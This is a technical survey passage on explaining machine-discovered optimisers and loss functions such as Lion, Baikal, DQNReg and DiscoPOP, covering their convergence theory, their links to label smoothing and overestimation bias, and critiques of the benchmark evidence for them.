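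Chen, Liu and colleagues use the loss $(\theta_1 - 1.5)^2 + \theta_2^2$ as an example. With $\lambda = 0.5$ the limit is 2, so Lion can reach the true minimum at $\theta_1 = 1.5$. With $\lambda = 1.5$ it stops at the limit, 0.67. Adding the more familiar penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\theta^2$ to the loss instead moves the minimum to $\theta_1 = 3/(2+\lambda)$, which is already 1.2 at $\lambda = 0.5$. Lion's weight decay changes the solution only when the true minimum lies beyond the limit. An experiment with a real image network is consistent with this, as the final training loss began to rise only when $\lambda$ exceeded about 0.56.

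The full proof covers Lion's two averages and steps of finite size. For finite steps, a measure of the distance from such a resting point, averaged over $T$ steps, shrinks in proportion to $1/(\alpha T) + \alpha$. The second term does not vanish with longer training, which makes sense because every Lion step has size $\alpha$. This theorem still assumes exact gradients. The researchers found $H$ by working backwards "with some guesswork" from the inequalities they needed, and they say they lack a physical intuition for it.

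### What the theory explains

The proof works for a family of optimisers that replace the sign with the slope of another convex function, each with its own constraint or penalty. Chen, Liu and colleagues tried several members of this family, and the original sign did best on a vision transformer and on GPT-2, a language model. On ResNet-50, which is not a transformer, the order was reversed. The search for Lion had used only transformers in its proxy tasks, so it may have selected the sign because it suits them.

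Muon belongs to the same family. According to *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025), its weight decay limits how much each weight matrix can stretch a vector, rather than the size of individual parameters. The proof uses the same kind of Lyapunov function. The theory first developed to explain Lion, an evolved program, therefore also covers Muon, which people designed.

The formula also shows the effect of changing the rule. *Cautious Weight Decay* (2025) analyses a version that skips weight decay for any parameter that the update is pushing away from zero. The Lyapunov function then lacks the term that produces the bound, so the modified optimiser searches for a minimum of the original loss without a constraint.

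The theory is less helpful for explaining why Lion works well. *Implicit Bias of AdamW* (2024) shows by a different method that AdamW has a similar connection to a limit on the largest parameter, so the limit can't be the difference between Lion and AdamW. The special weight on the newest gradient doesn't affect which problem Lion solves either, yet removing it lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point in the experiment with a single average.

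### Convergence rates

Real training uses noisy gradients, and later papers worked out how fast Lion converges with them. *Convergence Rate Analysis of LION* (2024) proved a rate of $\sqrt{d}\,T^{-1/4}$ for $d$ parameters and $T$ steps, but for training without a constraint it had to assume that the loss grows without limit as the parameters do. Jiang and Zhang (2025), in *Convergence Analysis of the Lion Optimizer in Centralized and Distributed Settings*, removed this assumption. Their theorem requires a smooth loss and gradient noise with zero mean and limited variance, and it guarantees that

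$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla f(\theta_t)\rVert_1 \le O\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{d}}{T^{1/4}}\right)$$

The left side is the sum of all the gradients' absolute values, averaged over training. Halving the guaranteed value takes 16 times as many steps. No method can improve on this dependence on $T$ under these assumptions, and ordinary gradient descent matches it. Jiang and Zhang also modified Lion's running average to reduce the noise. This improves the rate to $T^{-1/3}$ under a somewhat stronger smoothness assumption, so halving the guaranteed value takes 8 times as many steps. When $n$ machines share the work, $nT$ replaces $T$ in both rates. Jiang and Zhang also describe another 2025 result, by Sfyraki and Wang, who treated Lion as a case of the Frank–Wolfe method, a classical algorithm for constrained problems, and obtained a similar guarantee using large batches.

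Jiang and Zhang require $\alpha\lambda T \le \tfrac12$, so weight decay must be weak over the whole run. For the 7.5-billion-parameter language model, with $\alpha = 0.0001$, $\lambda = 0.01$ and about 100,000 steps, the product is 0.1. One of the image models in the same paper had $\alpha = 0.001$, $\lambda = 1$ and over 90,000 steps, so its product was above 90. Its learning rate fell during training, but not nearly enough to satisfy the condition.

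The theorem also places a condition on the two averages, which in the notation used here includes $1-\beta_1 \le \sqrt{1-\beta_2}$. Lion's defaults meet this with equality, since $0.1 = \sqrt{0.01}$. The raw program's constants don't meet it, because $\sqrt{0.0018}$ is only 0.042. The theorem for the rounded constants therefore does not apply to the program that evolution found, though that program may still converge.

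In 2026 *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* gave the first guarantee for noise that has occasional extreme values and may have infinite variance. It also relaxed the limit on $\alpha\lambda T$, but only from 0.5 to about 0.69 for long runs. Under its conditions no parameter exceeds $2/(3\lambda)$, so none reaches the bound of $1/\lambda$. These rates therefore describe Lion when weight decay is too weak for the constraint to matter.

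### Lion in recent tests

Lion did well in the original experiments, especially on image models, where it raised accuracy by up to two percentage points over AdamW. On the largest language-model dataset, however, Chen, Liang and colleagues saw no difference in perplexity. They also found that Lion works better with large batches. For one image model, the best batch size was 4,096 with Lion and 256 with AdamW. A small batch gives a noisy gradient, and the sign function turns a tiny error around zero into a full step in the wrong direction.

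Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, confirmed this on language models. They trained 2,900 models to compare 11 optimisers. Lion did poorly with batches of 16,000 tokens but much better with batches eight times that size. It beat AdamW on a model with 124 million parameters when the learning rate rose over at least the first 8,000 steps, instead of the usual 2,000. On a model with 720 million parameters, however, Lion did worse than AdamW, even with batches of a million tokens.

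A fair comparison depends on tuning each optimiser separately. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, found that the best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion and 0.1 for AdamW, so using AdamW's setting for both would put Lion at a disadvantage. They also showed that many earlier papers had tuned AdamW badly, which made new optimisers look better than they were. After careful tuning, Lion and the other methods that treat each parameter separately were on average less than 1.2 times as fast as AdamW. Methods that use the matrix structure of the weights, such as Muon, were about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW on models below 520 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion.

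Interest has since moved to Muon. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls it the first serious challenger to AdamW and lists GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the large models trained with it. An October 2026 benchmark, *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, compares only Muon and AdamW. With equal data, Muon reached a lower test loss in all 20 paired runs. But its steps take longer, and with equal training time AdamW did better on language models. The search that found Lion could hardly have found Muon, because the search's list of functions lacked the matrix operations Muon needs.

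## Explaining loss functions evolved as expressions

Evolutionary search can also produce a loss function directly as a formula, and the best one found is sometimes short enough to write on one line. Such a formula may need little of the clean-up that Lion needed, but researchers still have to explain why models train better with it. To do so, they work out how the formula affects the gradient and compare it with methods they already understand.

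### Growing a loss as a tree

Like PySR, which evolves formulas, genetic programming evolves losses as trees whose leaves include the label $y$ and the model's prediction $p$. In classification, for each class, $y$ is 1 if the class is correct and 0 otherwise, and $p$ is the predicted probability of the class. The total loss is the sum over all classes.

Gonzalez and Miikkulainen (2019), in *Improved Training Speed, Accuracy, and Data Utilization Through Loss Function Optimization*, represented loss functions as trees built from seven operators. They scored each tree by the accuracy of a small digit-recognition network after 2,000 training steps, a tenth of a full run. An evolution strategy then tuned the numbers in the best formula. Running one evolutionary search after another took a lot of computation, about 171 GPU-days for one network on the CIFAR-10 images.

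Raymond, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Symbolic Model-Agnostic Loss Functions via Meta-Learning*, replaced the second search with gradient descent. Their method, EvoMAL, works as follows:

1. Genetic programming proposes a tree made from 12 operators. If the label or the prediction is missing, the method replaces a random leaf with an operation on both.
2. Every edge of the tree gets an adjustable weight, which starts near 1.
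3. A fresh model takes one training step with this loss. The method measures the updated model's ordinary cross-entropy and backpropagates through the step to improve the edge weights. It does this 250 times, resetting the model each time.
4. A model trains with the finished loss for 500 steps, and its error rate becomes the tree's score.

The population has only 25 trees and evolves for 50 generations. Quick checks reject unpromising trees and detect near-duplicates, so only about a quarter of the trees reach step 4. On CIFAR-10, a search took 1.7 GPU-days on average.

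EvoMAL's losses gave a lower average error than cross-entropy in 12 of 13 combinations of image dataset and model, with five runs each. Some of the differences are well within the variation between runs.

| Dataset and model | Error with cross-entropy | Error with EvoMAL's losses |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 2.03% | 1.00% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 6.58% | 5.28% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 5.48% | 4.84% |
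| CIFAR-10, PreResNet | 6.61% | 6.55% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 22.93% | 22.76% |
| CIFAR-100, PyramidNet | 25.27% | 26.64% |

Losses found on CIFAR-10 did not always help on CIFAR-100. With ResNet-18 they reduced the error from 24.7% to 23.3%, but with AlexNet and VGG-16 they did worse than cross-entropy. Raymond and colleagues suspect meta-overfitting.

### From two evolved trees to one loss

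Two of the classification losses that EvoMAL found are

$$\mathcal{M}_a = \left|\log \sqrt{yp + \varepsilon}\right|, \qquad \mathcal{M}_e = \left|\log (yp + \varepsilon)^2\right|$$

where $\varepsilon = 10^{-7}$ prevents a logarithm of zero. Because $\log z^k = k \log z$, the first is $\tfrac12|\log(yp+\varepsilon)|$ and the second is $2|\log(yp+\varepsilon)|$. They differ only by a factor of four.

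For the wrong classes $y$ is 0, so the loss is a constant and has no gradient. For the correct class we can ignore $\varepsilon$. The trained edge weights also reduce to two numbers. Weights outside the logarithm scale the loss, and those inside it multiply $p$ by a constant. The result is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACE}} = \varphi_0\, y\, |\log(\varphi_1 p)|$$

which Raymond (2025), in *Meta-Learning Loss Functions for Deep Neural Networks*, calls the Absolute Cross-Entropy loss.

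With $\varphi_0 = \varphi_1 = 1$ this is ordinary cross-entropy, because $\log p$ is never positive and the absolute value only changes its sign. Raymond derives this equivalence for the start of training and for the limit of zero training error, but it holds for every $p$. He presents it as a rediscovery of cross-entropy from data, which is a little generous because the logarithm was among the operators and step 3 uses cross-entropy to train the constants.

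The factor $\varphi_0$ multiplies the gradient, so in plain gradient descent a loss with $\varphi_0 = 2$ and a learning rate of 0.01 trains exactly like one with $\varphi_0 = 1$ and a learning rate of 0.02. The effect of $\varphi_1$ is more interesting. The slope with respect to $p$ is

$$-\frac{\varphi_0}{p} \ \text{ for } p < \frac{1}{\varphi_1}, \qquad +\frac{\varphi_0}{p} \ \text{ for } p > \frac{1}{\varphi_1}$$

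So $\varphi_1$ changes only the point where the slope reverses. If $\varphi_1 = 1.1$, the loss is lowest at $p = 1/1.1 \approx 0.91$, and when the model's confidence in the correct class is above that point, training lowers it.

The published list of evolved losses is easy to misread because it leaves out these constants. Raymond and colleagues put $\mathcal{M}_a$ in a group that resembles cross-entropy and $\mathcal{M}_e$ in a group that penalises confident correct answers. The printed formulas differ only in scale, so that distinction must come from $\varphi_1$. Another loss on the list is $\log(yp) + \big(\sqrt{\log(yp)}\big)^2$. EvoMAL's square root takes the absolute value first, so for the correct class the printed formula is $\log p + |\log p|$, which is zero for every $p$. This loss can train a model only if its constants stop the two terms from cancelling. With weights of 1 and 2,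 for example, it becomes cross-entropy.

### The link to label smoothing

Label smoothing is a standard way to discourage overconfidence. It replaces each label with

$$y(1-\xi) + \frac{\xi}{C}$$

where $C$ is the number of classes. With ten classes and $\xi = 0.1$, the correct label becomes 0.91 and each wrong one 0.01. Cross-entropy is then lowest when the prediction for the correct class is 0.91, almost exactly where the Absolute Cross-Entropy loss with $\varphi_1 = 1.1$ has its minimum. In general the two minima coincide when $\varphi_1 = 1/(1 - \xi + \xi/C)$.

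The link requires $\varphi_1 > 1$, because otherwise the minimum isn't at a probability below 1. (One passage in the 2022 appendix has $\varphi_1 > 0$, but the summary there and the later thesis give the correct condition.) Raymond also requires $\varphi_1 < 2$. An untrained model gives each class a probability of about $1/C$, and training must first raise the correct class's probability, which it does if $\varphi_1 < C$. A value below 2 meets this condition for any number of classes and keeps the minimum above one half, so the correct class still has the highest probability there.

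Even then, the losses agree only on direction, and only at the beginning and end of training. Raymond names their possible disagreement in between as a limitation. The losses also push differently on the model's raw score for the correct class, before softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Label smoothing pushes this score up by $0.91 - p$, which falls to zero at the minimum. The Absolute Cross-Entropy loss pushes it up by $1 - p$ until $p$ reaches 0.91, then down by $1 - p$. At the minimum its push jumps from +0.09 to −0.09, so training tends to step back and forth across it. As $p$ approaches 1, this loss's downward push shrinks to zero, while label smoothing's grows towards 0.09.

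To test the link, Raymond trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 and plotted its internal representations of the images. With $\varphi_1 = 1$, they looked like those from cross-entropy. With $\varphi_1 = 1.1$, the classes formed tighter, better separated clusters, much as with label smoothing at $\xi = 0.1$. This test compares plots rather than error rates, so it doesn't show how much of EvoMAL's improvement comes from $\varphi_1$.

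The explanation did lead to a new loss. The Absolute Cross-Entropy loss only needs the probability of the correct class, while ordinary label smoothing has to process every class. Raymond combined this saving with a smooth curve:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Sparse}} = -\left(1-\xi+\frac{\xi}{C}\right)\log p \;-\; \frac{\xi(C-1)}{C}\,\log\frac{1-p}{C-1}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the correct class, and the second term assumes that the wrong classes share the remaining probability equally. The loss has exactly the same minimum as label smoothing. Raymond estimates that with 10,000 classes and batches of 100, a million training steps would take 83 hours less than with ordinary label smoothing. Models trained with the new loss also often had lower error rates, by 0.5–1%, which he had not expected.

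### Baikal

The best-known loss from Gonzalez and Miikkulainen's search discourages confidence much more strongly. With $y_i$ for the labels and $p_i$ for the predictions, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Baikal}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{y_i}{p_i} - \log p_i\right)$$

for $n$ classes. They named it Baikal because a plot of the two-class version resembles the bed of the Siberian lake. The term $-\log p_i$ applies to every class, including the wrong ones, so the loss grows without limit if the model rules any class out.

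Gonzalez and Miikkulainen plotted the two-class version and found a minimum where the correct class has a probability $p$ near 0.71. The exact value for $n$ classes follows from the formula. Leaving out the factor $1/n$, which their version of cross-entropy also has, Baikal pushes the raw score of the correct class up by $1/p - np$. This is zero at $p = 1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.707 for two classes. The search used handwritten digits, which have ten classes, so the minimum is at 0.316 for the correct class and 0.076 for each wrong class. The model still picks the right digit, but its outputs are not reliable as probabilities.

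The table compares the upward push on the correct class's raw score for ten classes.

| $p$ | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing, $\xi = 0.1$ | Absolute Cross-Entropy, $\varphi_1 = 1.1$ | Baikal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 99.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 9.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.50 | −3.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 | −7.9 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.01 | −8.9 |

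Over ten networks per loss, average accuracy on the digits was 98.99% with cross-entropy, 99.33% with Baikal and 99.47% with a tuned version called BaikalCMA. Both improvements are statistically significant. BaikalCMA has six constants, but algebra reduces them to two that affect training. Compared with Baikal, the whole loss is 2.69 times larger, and the $y_i/p_i$ term has 1.84 times as much weight relative to the logarithm. The added weight moves the two-class minimum to 0.77, as Gonzalez and Miikkulainen report, and the ten-class minimum to 0.39.

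They attribute the better accuracy to implicit regularisation, meaning that the loss prevents overfitting without a separate penalty. Two observations support this. Networks trained with BaikalCMA had almost the same output distribution as networks trained with an explicit confidence penalty, and the advantage over cross-entropy grew as the training set shrank.

Gonzalez and Miikkulainen (2020), in *Effective Regularization Through Loss-Function Metalearning*, then developed a theory for a more uniform family of losses. Each member is a cubic polynomial in label and prediction with 12 evolved parameters, four of which do not affect the gradient. They analysed the untrained network and the network that has memorised its training data, an approach that Raymond later adopted. The evolved polynomials balanced a pull towards zero error against a push away from it. The family also contains a label-smoothed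 version of each of its members, because smoothing replaces the label with a linear function of the label, which keeps the polynomial cubic.

### Is it only a different learning rate?

In an untrained ten-class network, $p$ is about 0.1. At that value, Baikal's push is ten times that of cross-entropy, and BaikalCMA's is about 50 times. Gonzalez and Miikkulainen used a learning rate of 0.01 for all three losses and report no other setting for the digits, so the faster training they observed could come largely from bigger steps. Baikal's advantage on CIFAR-10 was also greatest in short runs, as we would expect if cross-entropy was training too slowly.

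These searches make the problem worse by scoring candidate losses on how quickly models train with them in the first 500 or 2,000 steps. Multiplying a good loss by a larger constant is an easy way to speed up early training.

We can make the objection precise for any loss $L(p)$ that depends only on the correct class. Its gradient equals that of cross-entropy multiplied by

$$w(p) = -p\,L'(p)$$

so $w$ acts as a separate learning-rate factor for each example. If $w$ is constant, the new loss is cross-entropy with another learning rate. For the Absolute Cross-Entropy loss, $w$ is $\varphi_0$ below $1/\varphi_1$ and $-\varphi_0$ above it. No ordinary learning-rate schedule can imitate that, because it would have to reverse the step for confident examples while leaving the others alone. Part of the effect is therefore real, but the formula can't tell us how much it contributes to accuracy.

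Raymond and colleagues tested the objection by training one CIFAR-10 model at a range of learning rates, five times each, with cross-entropy and with EvoMAL. At low learning rates EvoMAL had a large advantage, which they call artificial. At very high rates it also helped, but some runs failed. Near the best learning rate its advantage was smaller but consistent. They also note that earlier papers reported accuracy gains of up to 5%, and that they could not obtain gains that large against carefully tuned baselines.

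In a stricter control, Raymond learned a learning rate instead of a loss, using the same meta-training procedure for both. The loss in this experiment was a small neural network that changed during training, not an evolved formula, but the same objection applies. Over ten runs per task, the learned loss did better on nine of twelve tasks. The learned rate did better on the other three, which all used larger image models. The table shows error rates for two of these three tasks and two of the other nine. The last column comes from the 2022 experiments, which used the same architectures with more carefully tuned training.

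| Task | Cross-entropy, no schedule | Learned loss | Learned learning rate | Cross-entropy, 2022 settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 10.4% | 9.0% | 9.7% | 7.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 8.7% | 7.9% | 8.7% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, AllCNN-C | 10.3% | 8.4% | 6.6% | 7.6% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 30.5% | 26.7% | 22.9% | 22.9% |

In the last two rows, adapting the learning rate reduced the error about twice as much as adapting the loss. In every row, well-tuned cross-entropy beat the learned loss. The experiments may differ in other ways, but beating an untuned baseline is weak evidence that a learned loss is an improvement.

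Training with Adam is an easy way to partly control for a loss's scale, because Adam cancels constant factors in the gradient. *Kozax* (2025), a paper on a genetic programming library, evolves losses for a toy classifier trained with Adam, so a candidate loss can't win just by being multiplied by a constant. Adam still doesn't remove variation in the factor $w(p)$ between examples. *RLDiscover* (2026), a search in which a language model writes the candidates, accounts for constant factors when it counts discoveries. Its best program for balancing a pole used half the usual squared error, and *RLDiscover* lists this loss as unchanged because the learning rate can compensate for the half.

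### DQNReg

Reinforcement learning provides an even shorter formula. A deep Q-network (DQN) learns to predict the total future reward $Q(s,a)$ of each action and usually takes the action with the highest prediction. After an action with reward $r$ leads to state $s'$, its target and error are

$$Y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\text{targ}}(s', a'), \qquad \delta = Q(s,a) - Y$$

where $\gamma$ discounts later rewards and $Q_{\text{targ}}$ is an older copy of the network that stays fixed during the update. The usual loss is $\delta^2$.

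Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues (2021), in *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, searched for a better one with a population of 300 programs. They evaluated about 20,000 programs in three days on 300 CPUs. When the search began with random programs and trained on two simple control tasks, it rediscovered $\delta^2$. With only one task it found the same loss without the discount $\gamma$. Starting from the DQN loss and training on three small gridworlds, it found

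$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DQNReg}} = 0.1\,Q(s,a) + \delta^2$$

The best programs in that run all had the form $\delta^2 + kQ$.

DQNReg matched or beat DQN and double DQN, a standard improvement, on almost all the gridworld and control tasks. On a few gridworlds, it succeeded where the other methods never obtained a reward. It also did well on four Atari games, although meta-training used no images. The scores for the other methods come from their original papers.

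| Game | DQN | Double DQN | PPO | DQNReg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | 1,365 | 735 | 2,098 | 2,390 |
| Bowling | 50 | 68 | 40 | 81 |
| Boxing | 88 | 92 | 95 | 100 |
| Road Runner | 39,544 | 44,127 | 35,466 | 65,516 |

Co-Reyes and colleagues explain the extra term as a penalty on overestimated values. The maximum in $Y$ tends to select whichever estimate is too high, so DQN's predictions drift upwards, and the term $0.1Q$ pushes them down. The team compared each algorithm's predictions with true values from a hand-made optimal policy. DQN often overestimated the values. Double DQN underestimated them at first and then converged to the true values, while DQNReg's estimates stayed far too low.

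Completing the square shows why it never converges to the truth:

$$0.1\,Q + (Q - Y)^2 = \big(Q - (Y - 0.05)\big)^2 + \text{terms without } Q$$

Since $Y$ is fixed during the update, DQNReg has exactly the same gradient as DQN with 0.05 subtracted from every reward. The subtraction accumulates over an episode, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ and 100 steps left, it lowers the correct prediction by 3.2, in gridworlds where completing the task typically earns a reward of 1.

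This suggests another explanation, that a penalty of 0.05 per step gives the agent a reason to finish quickly. The penalty can also encourage exploration, because actions the agent has tried without success end up with lower predictions than untried ones. That would explain the gridworlds where the other methods found no reward. Double DQN also corrects overestimation, and its predictions were more accurate, but it found no reward there either.

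Setting the value at the end of an episode to $-0.05/(1-\gamma)$ instead of zero could help distinguish between the two explanations. All the correct predictions would then fall by the same amount, and finishing early would bring no extra benefit. If DQNReg's advantage disappeared, the per-step penalty would be the more likely cause.

The same search also produced DQNClipped:

$$\max\big[Q,\ \delta^2 + Y\big] + \max\big[\delta,\ \gamma\big(\max_{a'} Q_{\text{targ}}(s',a')\big)^2\big]$$

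Co-Reyes and colleagues say the first part minimises $Q$ when the prediction becomes too large. The condition $Q > \delta^2 + Y$ is equivalent to $\delta > \delta^2$, which holds only for errors between 0 and 1. Overestimates larger than 1 get the ordinary squared error. During training, the loss behaved like plain DQN about 95% of the time, and the extra minimisation of $Q$ occurred mostly near the beginning.

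### Explanations that fit too many losses

The two accounts of DQNReg show how easily a plausible explanation can follow a successful search. The comparison with label smoothing is similarly weak, because it checks only that a loss raises the probability of the correct class at the start of training and lowers it near certainty. Any smooth loss with a single minimum between $1/C$ and 1 passes this test. Baikal passes, although its push at $p = 0.99$ is about a hundred times that of label smoothing.

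Earlier researchers had suggested that learned losses work because they lead to flatter minima, where small changes to the parameters hardly raise the loss. This explanation can be tested, and Raymond and colleagues did so with two models on CIFAR-10. EvoMAL's losses reduced the error of both models. Their minima were flatter than cross-entropy's with AllCNN-C but sharper with AlexNet, so flatness can't be the whole explanation.

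The theory of the polynomial losses has been more successful. Gonzalez and Miikkulainen used its analysis of the untrained network to derive a condition that a loss must satisfy for a network to learn at all. They then used this condition to rule out bad candidates and make the search more efficient. They also predicted that less confident networks would better resist adversarial attacks (small input changes designed to fool a model), and their experiments supported this.

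A language model that writes candidate programs can add a comment explaining each change. *RLDiscover* ignores these comments and classifies each winning program by the code that runs. Three of its four best DQN programs changed the loss. One uses the Huber loss, which is less sensitive to large errors, and two use losses that treat overestimates and underestimates differently. Some of its winners for other algorithms start with an extra term or a softer minimum, phase it out during training, and end with exactly the standard rule, which takes the lower of two value estimates. Any explanation of why these programs do better has to concern the early part of training.

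## Objectives and update rules written as code by language models

A program that evolves by random mutation comes with no explanation, so people had to work out what Lion and Baikal do. A language model that writes a loss function or optimiser also names the variables, adds comments and usually gives a reason for each change, which makes the code much easier to read. But the reasons are guesses until someone tests them, and some describe lines that never run.

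### From prompt to score and back

Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, used a simple version of the search:

1. The prompt describes the task, specifies the function's inputs and shows existing loss functions with their scores.
2. GPT-4 replies with its reasoning, a name for a new function and the Python code.
3. A quick test checks that the code runs. If it fails, GPT-4 gets the error message and tries again.
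4. A model trains with the new loss, and a benchmark scores the model.
5. The score goes back to GPT-4, which proposes the next function.

Other systems keep a population of programs instead of a single conversation, and ask the language model to rewrite one program or combine two.

Most of a language model's proposals resemble something that already works, so the search needs far fewer of them than random mutation does. Lu and colleagues evaluated about 100 loss functions, while the search that found DQNReg evaluated about 20,000 programs. The scores in the prompt also matter. In a small trial on CIFAR-10 images, GPT-4 first proposed cross-entropy with label smoothing, then a squared error, then a better-performing mixture of the two. Without the scores, it did worse and failed to refine its ideas.

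### DiscoPOP's blend of two losses

The main search looked for a loss that trains a language model on human preferences. (Chris Lu had also led the 2022 work on drift functions.) The data are pairs of responses to the same prompt $x$, where a person chose $y_w$ and rejected $y_l$. Training compares the model $\pi$ with the version it started from, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\rho = \log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}$$

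$\rho$ starts at zero and becomes positive when the model shifts towards the chosen response. Direct Preference Optimization, the usual meaning of DPO, minimises $\log(1+e^{-\beta\rho})$, where $\beta$ controls how strongly training holds the model near its starting point. GPT-4 could replace this loss with any function of the same four probabilities. *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) instead describes tuning the parameters of a loss on simulated robots and then transferring the loss to language models.

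The best-known result is DiscoPOP:

$$f = \big(1-\sigma(\beta\rho/\tau)\big)\log(1+e^{-\beta\rho}) + \sigma(\beta\rho/\tau)\,e^{-\beta\rho}, \qquad \tau = 0.05$$

The sigmoid $\sigma$ sets the mixture of two known losses. Nearly all the weight is on the DPO loss when $\rho$ is very negative and on the exponential loss when $\rho$ is large, and each gets half at $\rho = 0$. GPT-4's code used $\sigma(\rho)$ as the weight. The researchers added $\tau$ so that the mixture would depend only on $\beta\rho$, which leaves the weight unchanged at $\beta = 0.05$, the only value used in the search.

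A 7-billion-parameter model trained with DiscoPOP scored 7.92 out of 10 on the benchmark used in the search, against 7.89 with DPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which was not used in the search, its answers beat GPT-4's 13.2% of the time, compared with 11.2% for DPO; each figure has a standard error of about one percentage point. The two losses performed about equally well on summarisation. The loss with the highest search score (7.98) did slightly worse than DPO on AlpacaEval, which may be a sign of meta-overfitting.

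### A loss that starts by pushing the wrong way

DPO's loss always falls as $\rho$ rises, but DiscoPOP's has a bump in the middle, which makes it non-convex. These are the values at $\beta = 0.05$. A negative slope means that training raises $\rho$.

| $\rho$ | DiscoPOP loss | DiscoPOP slope | DPO slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 1.313 | −0.037 | −0.037 |
| −5 | 0.829 | −0.025 | −0.028 |
| −2.37 | 0.786 | 0 (local minimum) | −0.026 |
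| 0 | 0.847 | +0.039 | −0.025 |
| 1.44 | 0.878 | 0 (local maximum) | −0.024 |
| 5 | 0.777 | −0.037 | −0.022 |
| 20 | 0.368 | −0.018 | −0.013 |

Lu and colleagues, who found the bump, suggest that it might act as a curriculum or add useful randomness. (They label the two turning points as values of $\beta\rho$, but the numbers fit the formula only as values of $\rho$.) Every pair begins at $\rho = 0$, where the gradient points in the opposite direction to DPO's and is 1.57 times as large, so training begins by favouring the rejected responses. Most pairs nevertheless end up beyond the bump, and we can't tell from the formula alone how they get there.

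The shape helps to explain some failures. The turning points move in proportion to $1/\beta$, so at $\beta = 0.01$ the maximum is at $\rho = 7.2$, much further from the starting point. In an experiment on writing positive film reviews, the model trained with this setting got stuck writing mostly negative ones. With $\beta$ at 2.5 or more, the bump is narrow and steep, and training collapsed after a spike in the loss.

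The researchers also suggest that pairs with unreliable labels tend to fall on the bump. In the film-review data, 1.35% of the pairs lay between the two turning points, and the two reviews in each differed by an average of only 0.98 on a sentiment score, compared with 3.9 for all other pairs. But the published averages are consistent only if the figures for the two outer regions have been swapped. With that correction, pairs to the left of the minimum differ by 1.14, hardly more than those on the bump. So the model has trouble with ambiguous pairs in general, and we would expect the same with DPO. A model trained with DPO on the same data would have been the obvious comparison.

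Another candidate mixes the same two losses in equal parts for every $\rho$, so it has no bump and serves as an ablation of the varying weight. It matched DiscoPOP on the search benchmark (7.93) but reached only 10.3% on AlpacaEval. The varying weight may therefore help, though the comparison uses only one training run for each loss.

### Evolving five parts of a reinforcement-learning program

*RLDiscover* applies the loop to whole reinforcement-learning programs. It starts from PPO, DQN or Soft Actor-Critic (SAC). SAC trains a policy together with two critics, which are networks that predict future reward. Each program has five replaceable functions, which compute the encoding of observations, the critic's target, the critic's loss, the policy's loss and an exploration bonus.

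The search is limited to 240 candidates per task. At first the language model changes one function at a time, and the system gives more attempts to functions where changes have improved results. The system then merges the best versions, after which the model may rewrite several functions at once. After each round, the system adds short notes to the next prompt on how the best candidates differed from the others.

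Each search trains about 230 candidates for 50,000 steps with one seed, about 18 of them for 200,000 steps with two seeds, and the best five for a million steps with three. This takes about 87 GPU-hours, compared with about 1,330 for training every candidate fully. However, the staged schedule can discard programs that learn slowly at first but would have done well in the end.

The evolved programs beat their starting points on all 26 combinations of task and algorithm, with median gains of 40% for SAC, 84% for PPO and 32% for DQN. Weak starting programs account for part of these gains. For SAC on nine tasks, searches that started from stronger public code produced a median gain of only 2.6%, and six of the nine gains were smaller than the variation between seeds. Some of the largest gains are also unreliable. On one robot-arm task the average return rose from 7 to 965, but the three seeds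 behind that average scored 2,887, 3 and 4.

### An adaptive loss for the critic

For a simulated two-legged walker, the search replaced SAC's squared error with a loss that adjusts itself during training. Let $e$ be the critic's prediction minus its target:

$$\delta \leftarrow 0.99\,\delta + 0.01\,q_{0.9}(|e|), \qquad h(e) = \begin{cases} e^2/2\delta & |e| < \delta \\ |e| - \delta/2 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

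$$w = 0.55 + 0.2\,\sigma(D - \bar D), \qquad \text{loss} = \begin{cases} w\,h(e) & e > 0 \\ (1-w)\,h(e) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The function $h$ is a scaled Huber loss, quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, so a single bad target can't dominate an update. The boundary $\delta$ follows the 90th percentile of recent errors, so the loss treats roughly the largest tenth as outliers.

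The weight $w$ makes the loss penalise overestimates more than underestimates. $D$ is the average disagreement between the two critics, and $\bar D$ is its running average. When disagreement is at its usual level, $w = 0.65$ and the penalty for an overestimate is 1.86 times that for an equally large underestimate. If the target is 0 half the time and 10 the other half, a critic trained with squared error learns to predict 5, while one trained with this loss learns to predict 3.5, provided both errors are below $\delta$. The loss therefore biases the critic towards low estimates, as DQNReg does, and the bias grows when the two critics disagree more than usual.

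*RLDiscover* cites this program as an example of thresholds that adapt to each task, which is true of $\delta$ but not of $w$. If all rewards become 100 times larger, a disagreement 0.02 above average becomes 2 above average, and $w$ rises from 0.651 to 0.726. The program still improved results on seven of eight other locomotion tasks.

### Learning from imagined plans

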